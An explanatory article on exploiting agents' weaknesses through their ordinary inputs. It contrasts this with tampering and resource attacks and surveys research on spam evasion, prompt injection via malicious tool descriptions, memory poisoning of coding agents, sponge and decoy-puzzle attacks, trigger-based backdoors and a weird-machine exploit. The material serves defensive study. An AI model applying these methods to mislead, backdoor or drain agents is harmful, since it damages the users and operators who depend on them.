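# Weakness exploitation: making an agent fail by giving it situations its software cannot handle

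## What it means to exploit an agent's weakness

Weakness exploitation means making an agent fail by presenting it, through its ordinary inputs, with situations that its unaltered software handles badly. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions to carry out a task, such as a game-playing program, a self-driving car, a trading program, or a language model that reads web pages and fills in forms for its user. The attacker arranges the surroundings and lets the agent, here called the victim, act. Rewriting the agent's code (tampering) and running down its battery or budget (a resource attack) are different kinds of attack.

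Suppose a delivery robot stops whenever its camera reports a person within a metre. Someone who wants the delivery to fail stands a shop mannequin on the pavement in front of it. The robot stops, the mannequin stays where it is, and the parcel never arrives, although every component has worked as built. The weakness is in the stopping rule, whose designer assumed that people would move on. Even if the camera software made a mistake by reporting a mannequin as a person, an accomplice standing on the same spot would stop the robot just as well without any such mistake.

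### The agent's loop

An agent works in a cycle. Its sensors turn the current situation into an observation, a rule called its policy turns the observation into an action, and the action helps produce the next situation. Some policies are learned through training. In reinforcement learning, for example, an agent interacts with an environment and learns a policy that maximises its reward (NIST, 2025). Programmers write other policies directly, such as the robot's stopping rule.

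Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that chosen inputs can fool both hand-written and learned classifiers. They can also fool people, as camouflage and disguises do. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* describes a case that resembles the mannequin example. Before D-Day, the Allies set out balloons painted to look like tanks, and German reconnaissance mistook them for an army.

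The policy chooses an action using only the observation. If a mannequin and a pedestrian produce the same observation, the policy chooses the same action for both, so the attacker can use whichever is cheaper. The cycle of observation and action can also prolong a failure. When the robot stops, the scene stays the same, so the next observation matches the last one and the policy chooses to stop again, for as long as the mannequin stands there. Unlike a photo-sorting program's error in labeling one photograph, an agent's error affects the situations it encounters next. Many agents do remember earlier observations, and a robot with a timer might turn round after five minutes and try another street. Its attacker would then need a situation that defeats the timer as well.

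### Average case and worst case

Developers usually judge a policy by how it does on the situations they expect. For a learned agent these come from the training distribution, meaning the range of situations from which the agent was trained and how often each occurred. For a programmed agent the designer's assumptions play the same part. The usual measure is the average-case loss:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,\ell(\pi, x)\,]$$

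Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ is a situation, and $\ell(\pi, x)$ is the policy's loss in that situation. The loss is 0 if the parcel arrives and 1 if it does not, or the probability of failure if the outcome is partly random. $D$ is the training distribution, and $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}$ is the average over situations drawn from it, which weights each situation by how common it is.

An attacker has no reason to draw situations from $D$. What matters then is the worst-case loss:

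$$L_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \max_{x \in A} \ell(\pi, x)$$

$A$ is the set of situations the attacker can bring about, and the maximum picks out the one with the largest loss. $D$ no longer appears in the formula because how rarely a situation arises by itself doesn't matter once the attacker can produce it at will.

Suppose the robot meets 100,000 kinds of situation, all equally common, and fails in one of them. Its average-case loss is 0.00001. A fleet making 1,000 deliveries a day would lose a parcel about once in a hundred days, and a tester who ran 10,000 randomly drawn deliveries would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault. If the attacker can reproduce that situation, the robot fails every time, so the worst-case loss is 1. An attacker who stages it for just one delivery in a hundred makes the fleet lose ten parcels a day, a thousand times the ordinary rate.

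Searching for an agent's weaknesses can reveal failures much faster than random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five simulated humanoid figures to stand, then started them from random postures. The median figure fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers then trained a second network to predict which postures lead to a fall, using data that included falls by earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent. They drew batches of postures from the same random source as before and ran only the one in each batch that the network rated most dangerous. The first fall came after about 33 episodes. In a driving simulator, the same method cut the search for a crash from 1,000 episodes to 5.

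One fall in 33 episodes implies that at least one starting posture gives the humanoid at least a 1 in 33 chance of falling, about three thousand times the average. The chance from the worst posture may be much higher. The searchers had the agent's training records, which an outsider would normally lack.

Uesato and colleagues add two results that apply well beyond humanoids. First, an adversary who knew every situation's failure probability and wanted a failure in the fewest expected attempts would repeat the most failure-prone situation, so an attack doesn't need variety. Second, a tester who relies on random trials needs at least $1/\varepsilon$ of them to become confident that the failure rate is below $\varepsilon$. For a car that must crash less than once in 100 million miles, testers would need to drive at least 100 million miles.

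### Unfamiliar, harmful and chosen inputs

Unfamiliar inputs, inputs that cause failure, and inputs that someone chose because they cause failure are different things, though people often confuse them. An unfamiliar input may not make an agent fail, a familiar one may, and an input that causes failure may not have been chosen by anyone for that reason.

An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution or the designer's assumptions made very unlikely or left out. A child in a dinosaur costume is probably such an input. The robot may still detect a person and stop, then deliver the parcel after the child wanders off. A Saturday queue outside a bakery is a familiar input, but it can hold the robot up until the delivery fails, even though nobody in the queue intends it. An adversarial input is one that an attacker chooses because the robot handles it badly. The mannequin is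 an adversarial input, and so is the accomplice, even though he looks like the other pedestrians the camera has recorded.

Gilmer and colleagues define adversarial examples in a similar way. An input is adversarial if an adversary supplied it, even if the input itself is ordinary. In the humanoid experiment, for instance, every posture that the search tried came from the ordinary distribution. A detector that flagged only strange inputs would miss attacks that use ordinary ones.

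NIST's classification of attacks leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but the same defect can cause failures with or without an adversary. The bakery queue and the accomplice, for example, stop the robot through the same rule. The damage depends on how often queues form in the first case and how often somebody wants a delivery to fail in the second.

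### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

The set $A$ in the worst-case formula comes from a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Biggio and Roli (2017) call these knowledge, capability and goal in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning.

Security researchers call an attack untargeted when any failure satisfies the attacker. A prankster, for example, may be content with any failed delivery. A thief may instead need the robot to stop at one particular corner, which is a targeted attack and harder to arrange.

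An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from white-box, meaning full details, to black-box, meaning the attacker can do little more than supply inputs and observe outputs. NIST calls everything in between grey-box. White-box analysis shows how much harm an attack could do, while black-box attacks are more practical because they rely on interfaces that any user has. For example, whoever placed the mannequin only needed to have watched robots stop for pedestrians.

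Research and practice have differed most often over the attacker's capability. Much early work on image classifiers allowed the attacker only changes too small for a human to notice. Gilmer and colleagues argue that few real attackers work under such a limit. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture crudely to get past an automated copyright filter, because viewers want to see the fight and do not mind. Gilmer and colleagues instead set out a range of limits, from changes that nobody could detect, through inputs that merely look unsuspicious, to no limit at all. A mannequin on a pavement would look odd to a passer-by, but that matters only if a passer-by is likely to move it.

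Enlarging $A$ can raise the worst-case loss but never lower it, so calling an agent robust means little without specifying the attacker. If the attacker may carry the robot off in a van, every policy fails and we learn nothing from the test. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask for threat models under which neither side always wins. They also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who sees the attack before building the system can train on examples of it, but in practice the developer usually releases the agent first and the attacker then studies it.

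### From spam filters to autonomous systems

NIST finds early instances of such attacks in work by Kearns and Li in 1988. Sustained research began in 2004, with email. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter, of a type called naive Bayes, adds up evidence from the separate features $x_i$ of a message, such as the presence of a given word:

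$$\log \frac{P(\text{spam} \mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate} \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

The left side is the filter's estimate, on a logarithmic scale, of how much more likely the message $x$ is to be spam than legitimate mail. The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall. Each term in the sum is positive if its feature is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message when the total passes a threshold. Because the filter adds the terms, a spammer can keep the sales pitch unchanged and add words that are more common in legitimate mail until the total falls below the threshold.

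Dalvi and colleagues tried this on a collection containing 481 spam messages. At one setting, the filter missed 94 of the unaltered messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, a tighter restriction, it missed 408. The experiment gave the spammer complete knowledge of the filter, which real spammers do not have, so it is a worst case in the sense above. Lowd and Meek soon dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning*, which gave efficient methods for learning enough about a filter of this general type to defeat it.

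The 2004 work also explains why an attack differs from ordinary change. Mail drifts over time as people take up new subjects. Some learning systems allow for this drift, but not for change that depends on the filter itself. Spammers choose words that the current filter lets through, so they change their spam when the filter changes. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers misspelt telltale words and then, from 2005, put their text inside images. Defenders began extracting text from the images, and spammers added noise to make the text unreadable to software. Researchers showed only around 2013 that small, calculated changes to a picture could mislead deep neural networks, and Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the whole field from that discovery.

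Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, extended the idea from spam filters, which make one decision about each message, to systems that decide for themselves what to do next. He argued that an autonomous system never has enough time, information or computing power to examine every option, so it relies on shortcuts to choose what to attend to and which goal to put first. Each shortcut can go wrong in its own way, and each such fault mode is a possible route of attack. An attacker could distract the system from its task by triggering the mechanisms that watch for new events, or could create a conflict between goals. One type in Atkinson's list, "compromised intent", is a conflict between an explicit goal and a standing policy. The mannequin creates this conflict because the robot has to deliver the parcel and keep clear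 of people, and it cannot do both while the mannequin stands there.

Atkinson suggested that an adversary might argue a system out of its correct beliefs through dialogue, years before language-model agents made that a practical worry. His paper is good evidence that the idea was in circulation by 2015. But he offered the central claim as a conjecture and ran no experiments, so the paper doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

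"Weakness exploitation" is a descriptive label for all of this, not an established term. Machine-learning researchers usually say "evasion", which fits spam that slips past a filter but not the mannequin, which works because the system notices it. NIST also reserves "evasion" for systems that classify or predict, and lists prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a language model then treats as an instruction, separately. MITRE's *CWE-1039*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, comes closer to the wider meaning because it covers both doctored road signs and manipulative chatbot prompts. But it covers only inputs that a system misidentifies, so it leaves out the accomplice on the pavement, whom the camera identifies correctly.

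## How weakness exploitation differs from tampering and resource attacks

Someone who wants the delivery robot to fail can change the situation it meets, the robot itself, or the supplies it runs on. The mannequin on the pavement changes the situation. An attacker with a stolen maintenance password could change the robot by raising the stopping distance in its settings from 1 metre to 30 metres, so that on a busy street somebody is nearly always close enough to halt it. Another attacker could chain a bicycle across the charging dock and wait for the battery to run down. The customer gets no parcel in any of these cases, but the operator has to make a different repair in each.

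The loss function $\ell(\pi, x)$ covers all of these attacks once it also takes account of supplies. Write it as $\ell(\pi, x, r)$, where $\pi$ now includes everything the agent stores, such as its settings, and $r$ is the supply of energy, computing time, money and so on. On an ordinary day the values are $\pi_0$, $x_0$ and $r_0$, and the parcel arrives. A prime marks whatever the attacker has changed:

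$$\ell(\pi_0, x', r_0) = 1 \qquad \ell(\pi', x_0, r_0) = 1 \qquad \ell(\pi_0, x_0, r') = 1$$

From left to right, these are weakness exploitation, tampering and a resource attack. An investigator can classify a failure by restoring one thing at a time and checking whether the parcel then arrives. In the weakness exploitation case, removing the mannequin frees the robot, but reinstalling its software or charging its battery does not.

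A bicycle blocking the charging dock is as much a part of the robot's surroundings as a mannequin, so the test is whether better software could have made the delivery with the same body and the same charge. A robot with a better rule could steer round the mannequin, but no software can make a robot drive on an empty battery. If there was a second dock 200 metres away and the robot never looked for it, the attacker also exploited a weakness. Walling off the whole street or carrying the robot away in a van is only obstruction, because better software would not help.

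The distinction also depends on where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. For a robot, the casing is a good enough boundary. For an agent built on a language model, *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such agents, offers a usable boundary called the "trusted computing base". It consists of the parts whose compromise undermines the security of the whole: the model's weights, the developer's standing instructions to it, the software that runs and confines its tools, its stored passwords, and the system that indexes its private documents. Users' messages, web pages and the output of tools lie outside it. Someone who rewrites the standing instructions is therefore tampering with the agent, while someone who puts misleading text on a web page is giving it an input.

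### Access, traces and recovery

| | Weakness exploitation | Tampering | Resource attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Mannequin on the pavement | 30-metre stopping distance | Bicycle across the charging dock |
| Access the attacker needs | Anything the agent observes | The agent's software, settings or memory | Anything the agent consumes, or the way to it |
| Trace | Intact software, an odd run of events | A changed file, often a login | A draining battery or a rising bill |
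| After the mannequin, password or bicycle is gone | The robot moves at its next observation | The robot keeps failing until someone restores the setting | The robot recovers once it has recharged |
| Main safeguard | A better policy, or less authority for the agent | Signed software and access control | Quotas and reserves |

Exploiting a weakness may need only access to a pavement, which anyone can use, while tampering may require a maintenance password, which few people have. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank attackers similarly in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a review of 128 papers on language-model agents. They consider an external attacker, who can only alter material that the agent may later retrieve, the most constrained but still highly realistic. They consider an internal attacker, who can reach the model or its memory, the most dangerous and the least practical.

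An attack that needs little access can still take a lot of effort. Finding a weakness less obvious than the stopping rule may take a long search, and stealing a password may then be easier. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that real attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers to attacks optimised against a particular model.

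The three kinds of attack also leave different traces. After tampering, the edited setting no longer matches the developer's copy. After the resource attack, the battery log shows when the charging stopped. In the mannequin case, the robot's log contains only entries it makes every day, "person ahead" and "stopped". They are unusual only in how long they continue, so an investigator has to read the whole sequence. Pustozerova and colleagues, who collected the views of 23 experts, make a similar point about language-model agents. A single input and output may be enough to explain an ordinary classifier's error, but to explain an attack on an agent, investigators may need records of the messages it received, the tools it used, and every time it read or wrote its memory.

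Such records are of little use if the agent can change them. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems, the software that manages a computer's files and programs. They checked whether the agents had counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a full counterpart, and 65 had none. An operating system keeps an audit trail that the audited program can't alter, whereas the agents write their own.

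Li and colleagues also explain that operating-system designers added each safeguard in the table to counter a specific threat. Signatures stop tampering by suppliers, and quotas stop one program from exhausting the machine. The nearest equivalent for hostile input is to run untrusted material with less authority. The agents they studied mostly lack this protection, because whatever the model outputs runs by default with all the user's powers. Reducing an agent's authority limits the damage from an exploited weakness, but the weakness remains until someone changes the policy.

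Removing the input ends the failure but may not undo the damage. If a false invoice misleads an agent into making a payment, deleting the invoice prevents a second payment but doesn't reverse the first. Some inputs also last longer than others. According to Dehghantanha, misleading text in a prompt lasts for a session, a poisoned document lasts as long as it stays in the search index, and a compromised supplier can keep delivering bad updates.

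### What signatures and rate limits can do

In code signing, the developer runs the finished software through a hash function, which turns it into a short number that changes if anyone alters even a single character, and then signs that number with a secret key. When the robot starts, it computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. If someone had edited the program, the check would fail and the robot would not start. The check would also catch the edited stopping distance if the developer had signed the settings along with the program, but developers often leave settings unsigned because operators need to adjust them.

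The mannequin changes $x$, but the check covers only $\pi$, so the robot passes before, during and after the attack. Signing even helps the attacker somewhat, because he can be sure that every robot in the fleet runs the same rule as the one he studied.

The same holds for ordinary bugs. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded in 1996 after its software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. Nobody had altered the software, so an integrity check would have approved it for launch. The Belfer Center's distinction between attacks on AI and traditional cyberattacks is therefore too sharp for agents in general. It holds that traditional attacks rely on bugs or human mistakes in code, while attacks on AI use limitations of the algorithms that nobody can currently fix.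 But the robot's stopping rule is a human mistake that a programmer could correct in an hour, and a signature protects against neither that mistake nor a flaw in a neural network.

Language-model agents widen the gap, because plain text can change what they do. After a year of staged attacks on agent systems, Microsoft (2026) added "agentic supply chain compromise" to its list of failure modes. Agents download tool descriptions from outside registries, and a malicious description can contain instructions that change the agent's behaviour "without touching any binary". An operator could sign an approved copy of each description, so that any later change would invalidate the signature. But if a description was malicious from the start, its signature confirms only who published it.

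Rate limits, which cap the number of requests an account may make in a given time, are a sensible defence against floods. Against weakness exploitation they can only delay the search. If the attacker needs $N$ trials to find a damaging situation, has $k$ accounts, and may make $q$ trials a day with each, the search takes

$$T = \frac{N}{kq}$$

days. The humanoid experiment by Uesato and colleagues shows how much depends on $N$. At ten trials a day, the 110,000 episodes of random testing would take 30 years, and the 33 of the guided search between three and four days. With ten accounts the guided search would be over on the first day. An outsider would probably need more trials than that, but one who buys the same model of robot, or downloads the same model weights, can search at home with no limit at all.

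A limit on trials can't stop an attacker who has already found the situation, because staging it takes only one trial. The limit can delay the attacker's search, but the delay helps only if the developer uses it, for instance to notice the probing or to find and repair the weakness first. The operator can't limit trials when the agent is on a public pavement.

### How other classifications divide the field

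In its 2025 taxonomy, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks on predictive systems into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion is the most similar to weakness exploitation, since it misleads a finished model, as spammers do. Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model, so it is a form of tampering. Privacy attacks extract information, for example by reconstructing training data from a model's answers. They don't make the agent fail at its task, so they fall outside the division into situation, agent and supplies.

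NIST lists availability, along with integrity and privacy, among the things an attacker may want to destroy. Availability doesn't correspond to any single one of the robot's problems, because the mannequin, the edited setting and the blocked dock all make deliveries unavailable. NIST counts both poisoning and energy-draining queries as ways to attack it. The term correctly describes the harm to the customer, but a mechanic can't use it to decide whether to inspect the street, the settings file or the battery.

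The 2026 surveys of language-model agents classify attacks in other ways again. Kim and colleagues sort them by the attacker's access, so their external group contains both misleading web pages and malicious code inside tools, which an operator would have to handle quite differently. None of their six routes of attack is specific to supplies. Dehghantanha starts from seven goals. One is resource abuse, which includes attacks that run up the victim's bill ("denial of cash"), and planting a backdoor and compromising a supplier are two others. He also lists the preconditions of each route and how long its effects last, so a reader can answer most of the questions about the robot from his table. However, a single route, such as a badly designed tool, can appear under several goals.

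Li and colleagues come closest to the division used here. In one passage, they describe prompt injection as hijacking by untrusted input, memory poisoning as tampering with an unprotected store, and exhausting an agent's computing allowance as denial of service. They present these as examples of old attacks in new forms and do not claim that every attack belongs to one of the three types.

Omohundro's earlier work discusses the ideas behind all three categories but doesn't divide attacks into them. In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued from economic theory that goal-seeking systems would tend to protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. These drives describe what an agent would try to do for itself, not types of attack. He discussed exploitable flaws separately, under rationality. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he observed that adversaries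 have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take money from it, for instance by offering bets that the agent accepts individually but that together guarantee a loss. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he defined a vulnerability as something that burns up resources without benefit to the agent, which combines weakness and resource loss. The three-way division is best treated as a working distinction for choosing repairs, not as an established taxonomy.

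### Cases that need two labels

For most attacks, the label determines where an investigator should look and which repair could work. A failure needs a second label when relying on the first alone would lead to an incomplete repair or a search in the wrong place. This happens when the attacker changes two things, or changes one thing that then changes another.

**Backdoors.** A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes an agent misbehave when a particular trigger appears and leaves it normal otherwise. Suppose a dishonest engineer adds a rule that makes the robot stop for as long as it can see a yellow umbrella. The altered robot delivers normally until somebody opens one. A robot with clean software ignores the umbrella:

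$$\ell(\pi', x_0, r_0) = 0 \qquad \ell(\pi_0, x', r_0) = 0 \qquad \ell(\pi', x', r_0) = 1$$

Taking the umbrella away frees the robot, so an investigator who tries nothing else will conclude that the robot has a weakness involving umbrellas. Restoring clean software also frees the robot and protects it against the next umbrella, so for the purposes of repair this is tampering.

It is hard to know that a copy is clean. If the engineer added the rule before the developer signed the software, the signature covers the rule too. Omohundro recalls an example from Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson described an altered compiler, a program that turns human-readable source code into a program a machine can run. The compiler inserted a backdoor into Unix, and it inserted its own alteration whenever it compiled a clean copy of itself. The source code of both programs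 contained no malicious code, so even a mathematical proof that the source was correct would have missed the backdoor.

In a learned policy, the hidden rule may be stored in the model's weights rather than in readable code. A tester without a trustworthy copy to compare against has to search for the trigger as for any other weakness, and ordinary testing is unlikely to find it because whoever planted the backdoor chose a trigger that rarely occurs. Whether an attack counts as tampering or weakness exploitation can also depend on the attacker. A stranger who discovers the umbrella rule and uses it hasn't tampered with the product, but is exploiting a weakness it already had when it was sold.

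**Inputs that drain resources.** Omohundro's 2007 talk describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. The bird used up energy through its own response to rivals, without the bumper taking anything from it.

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021) looked for inputs that make neural networks use far more energy or time than usual. One version of their attack needed no knowledge of the network's internals. It tried many inputs, measured the energy or time each one used, and made new candidates from those that used the most. The other version used the internals to calculate such inputs directly. The attacks increased energy consumption by a factor of 10 to 200, and the effect was much larger on language models. A language model processes text in fragments called tokens, so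 an odd string that breaks into many tokens, or leads to a long answer, takes more energy and time than a normal sentence of the same length.

Models that reason at length before answering give an attacker more to exploit. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid decoy puzzles in the kind of public text that such a model consults when it answers a question. The puzzles contained nothing harmful for safety filters to detect. The model could still answer correctly after working on them, so a user who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect an attack. The largest slowdowns they found were 18-fold on one set of questions and 46-fold on another, but these were not typical.

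A resource attack can waste more on an agent that works in many steps than on a model that answers once. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who controls only what an agent's tools return, not the agent or the system that runs it. The attacker can send back huge results, or error messages that keep the agent trying again. He can also exploit the model's rereading of the earlier conversation each time it runs. If a tool's reply adds $m$ tokens and the agent then runs the model $n$ more times with that reply still in the conversation, the reply adds $mn$ tokens of reading. A reply of 10,000 tokens followed by 38 further runs adds 380,000. Chen and colleagues cite another study that reported costs per query up to 658 times higher than normal. They count such an attack as successful even if the agent finishes its task, because the user has paid for the waste.

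These attacks are weakness exploitation in their method and resource attacks in their effect, and the two labels lead to different defences. Teaching the agent to skip irrelevant puzzles addresses one weakness, but token use remains unlimited if the attacker finds another. Chen and colleagues propose limiting token use directly, with a trusted controller that gives each part of the task a single token budget and checks the maximum each model run could use before allowing it. If $c_a$ is the number of tokens run $a$ uses and $q_a$ is the maximum the controller has approved, then $c_a \le q_a$ for every run, and the total stays within the budget whatever the tools return. This guarantee holds only while the controller is intact.

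A budget limits the resources an attacker can make an agent use, but the attacker can still exhaust the budget and interrupt the task. Chen and colleagues describe a dilemma for the agent, since retrying after every failure gives the attacker more chances to waste the budget, but giving up at once throws away useful progress.

**Poisoned memory.** Suppose the robot keeps a map and updates it from what it sees. The attacker leaves the mannequin in a narrow gateway for a week, and the robot records the gateway as blocked. After he takes the mannequin home, the robot goes on making a long detour and arriving late. He used nothing but the robot's ordinary inputs, yet removing the input no longer ends the failure. If $U$ is the rule by which the agent updates what it stores, then

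$$\pi_1 = U(\pi_0, x') \qquad \ell(\pi_1, x_0, r_0) = 1$$

The agent itself carried out the alteration, through a rule that its developer put there on purpose.

In a language-model agent, the equivalent is a planted sentence that the agent copies into its notes and reads back weeks later. The surveys disagree about how to classify this attack. Kim and colleagues list memory poisoning among the internal attacks because they assume an attacker who manipulates the memory directly. Pustozerova and colleagues group it with indirect prompt injection, among the attacks that an agent's autonomy makes possible. Each classification fits some cases, and the access an attacker needs depends on whether the agent writes down what strangers tell it.

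Li and colleagues tested the storage side on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They added a forged entry to a saved session record and then resumed the session. All three loaded the entry as a message from the user. The researchers edited the record themselves, so the experiment shows that the record lacks protection but not how often an outsider could get false material into it.

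Signing each memory would stop that forgery but not the gateway attack, because the robot really did write "blocked" and would have signed it. An operator therefore needs to know which observation led to each entry, so that after finding one false memory she can remove the others from the same source. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the evidence may be gone by then. EU law requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, and an attacker who plants false memories gradually may go unnoticed for longer. Deleting the entry repairs the tampering, but the attacker can bring the mannequin back unless the operator also changes the update rule.

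Flooding a server with requests can change how an agent behaves. Suppose a robot sends its camera pictures to a remote server, which recognises obstacles for it. When the server is slow to answer, the robot switches to a simpler onboard detector, which the developer tested only in an empty yard. An attacker floods the server, so the robot switches to the simpler detector. On an ordinary street, that detector mistakes every litter bin for a person, and the robot stops at each one.

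The attacker has changed only the supplies, so restoring the server's capacity gets the parcel moving, just as recharging does after the bicycle attack. But unlike with an empty battery, better software could have made the delivery with what was left, because a better onboard detector would have handled the street without the server. The flood is therefore a resource attack that exposes a weakness, and the attacker doesn't need to stage any unusual situation in the street.

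Many systems have modes that start only when a resource runs short. In the design by Chen and colleagues, an agent that exhausts its allowance stops ordinary work and may continue only in a recovery mode, using a separate pool of tokens that it cannot refill. They describe recovery as best-effort and do not guarantee it under every intensity of attack. An attacker who can drain the allowance can also choose when the agent enters recovery mode, so the recovery code needs the same adversarial testing as the rest of the software. If the fallback is to shut down, as Omohundro recommended whenever conditions leave tightly specified bounds, the attacker can halt the agent by draining its allowance.

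With extra server capacity, the robot would switch to its simple detector less often, but the detector would be as bad as before. The developer could find the fault by running the robot for a week in real streets with the server turned off.

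## Why agents have situations they cannot handle

The delivery robot's stopping rule fails because its designer assumed that people would move away. Every program depends on such assumptions, and a false one does no harm until a situation contradicts it. Investigators can usually trace a failure in ordinary software to a faulty line of code, but a learned policy has no such line, and researchers still disagree about why these policies fail.

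### A fault that waits for its situation

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket flew normally for about 37 seconds, then swerved, broke up and exploded, though nobody had attacked it. *Today's infrastructure is vulnerable* (Omohundro, 2013) values the rocket at $500 million. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to a single conversion between two number formats.

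Ariane 5 had two navigation units, one active and one on standby, that measured the rocket's motion and sent the data to its main computer. Their software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. One routine calculated a quantity related to horizontal speed as a 64-bit number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed $2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the quantity exceeded that limit and the conversion produced an error.

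The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error, so the active unit shut down. The standby unit had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The main computer then received a diagnostic pattern from the failed unit, treated it as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, and the air tore off its boosters.

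The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload under 80%, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked this reasoning against the new rocket's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. The routine served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989.

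The standby unit did not help because it ran the same software on the same flight. If two units break down randomly and independently, each on 1 flight in 1,000, both break down on about 1 flight in a million. But if every situation that makes one fail also makes the other fail, both fail on 1 flight in 1,000. The Board criticised a design culture that had prepared only for random hardware failures.

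Omohundro contrasts bugs like the Ariane fault, which better development and testing can help eliminate, with security breaches, which come from people who look for vulnerabilities. The Ariane fault had no effect until somebody built a faster rocket. An attacker who had read the code would have started from the unprotected conversion and looked for a way to push the number past 32,767.

### Weird machines

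The navigation units stopped when the error occurred. Many programs instead keep running after an error, and an attacker may be able to control what they do next. Security researchers call the result a weird machine, a term that Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk.

Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, formally defined the idea. A designer has an intended machine in mind, with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer, whose memory can hold far more combinations of values than the intended machine has states. Some combinations represent an intended state, and others occur briefly on the way from one intended state to the next. Dullien calls all the rest weird states. If the computer enters one, the program goes on applying its ordinary rules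 to values that have no meaning in the design. Each further input changes memory in a way the designer never considered, so the attacker's inputs act as instructions for an accidental computer.

In this account, an exploit is a program for that accidental computer. The attacker prepares the memory, triggers the weird state, and then sends inputs that make the software break one of its security rules. A weird state that can't lead to a broken rule is only a malfunction.

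Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Anyone who sends the right password receives the secret, and the server deletes the pair. The security rule is that an attacker should do no better than guessing among roughly four billion passwords. Dullien wrote two versions of the server and let the attacker flip one bit of memory, once, anywhere outside the processor's registers.

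One version keeps its pairs in a linked list, where each record has three cells: a password, a secret, and the address of the next record. The attacker stores some pairs of his own, waits until the victim's pair is stored beside them, and then removes and re-enters his own until the addresses link up as he wants. Then he flips a bit so that one address points one cell too far. The server now starts reading a record at the wrong cell, so it treats the attacker's secret as a password, the next address as a secret, and the victim's password as an address.

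The attacker sends the number he stored as his secret. The server finds a match, returns the supposed secret and marks the three cells as free, which writes a housekeeping number, 12, over the victim's password. The attacker then sends 12 and receives the victim's secret. Apart from the flipped bit, the server carried out only its normal operations.

The other version keeps the pairs in a plain table and searches it from the top. Dullien proved that the same attacker gains almost nothing there, because anything achieved by flipping a bit could also be achieved without that power by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. Both versions implement the same design, so a program can be exploitable even if its design looks safe.

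In practice, a programming mistake usually corrupts the memory, and the attacker triggers it with an ordinary input, such as a message longer than the space reserved for it. Flipping a bit directly would be tampering. Experts have often wrongly judged such corruptions harmless. A defender can show that no attack exists only by considering every weird state and everything that could follow from it, while an attacker needs just one working sequence of inputs to show that an attack is possible.

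Dullien recommends defences that detect corrupted states and end the program quickly. That suits a server, which an operator can restart, better than it suits a moving agent. The Ariane units detected their error and stopped, and the Board judged that the decision to stop proved fatal.

The mannequin attack exploits a poor rule for a state that the robot's designer defined: "Person ahead, stop." It doesn't need a weird machine. An attacker can look for bad rules in the intended states as well as for ways to get the robot out of those states.

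### Gaps in the training data

A learned policy is trained on examples, and few of them cover rare situations. The obvious explanation for the policy's weaknesses is that training never determined what it should do where examples were missing.

Such policies do behave strangely in situations that testers overlook. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) examined a network that computes how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Testers had usually checked such networks on a grid of sample situations. Sotoudeh and Thakur calculated the output at every point along straight lines between situations. They found a patch of strong left turns inside a region of weak left turns, which their comparison grid had missed. They also found a large area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could make it turn weakly left, towards the intruder. The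 paper does not show that missing data caused these outputs.

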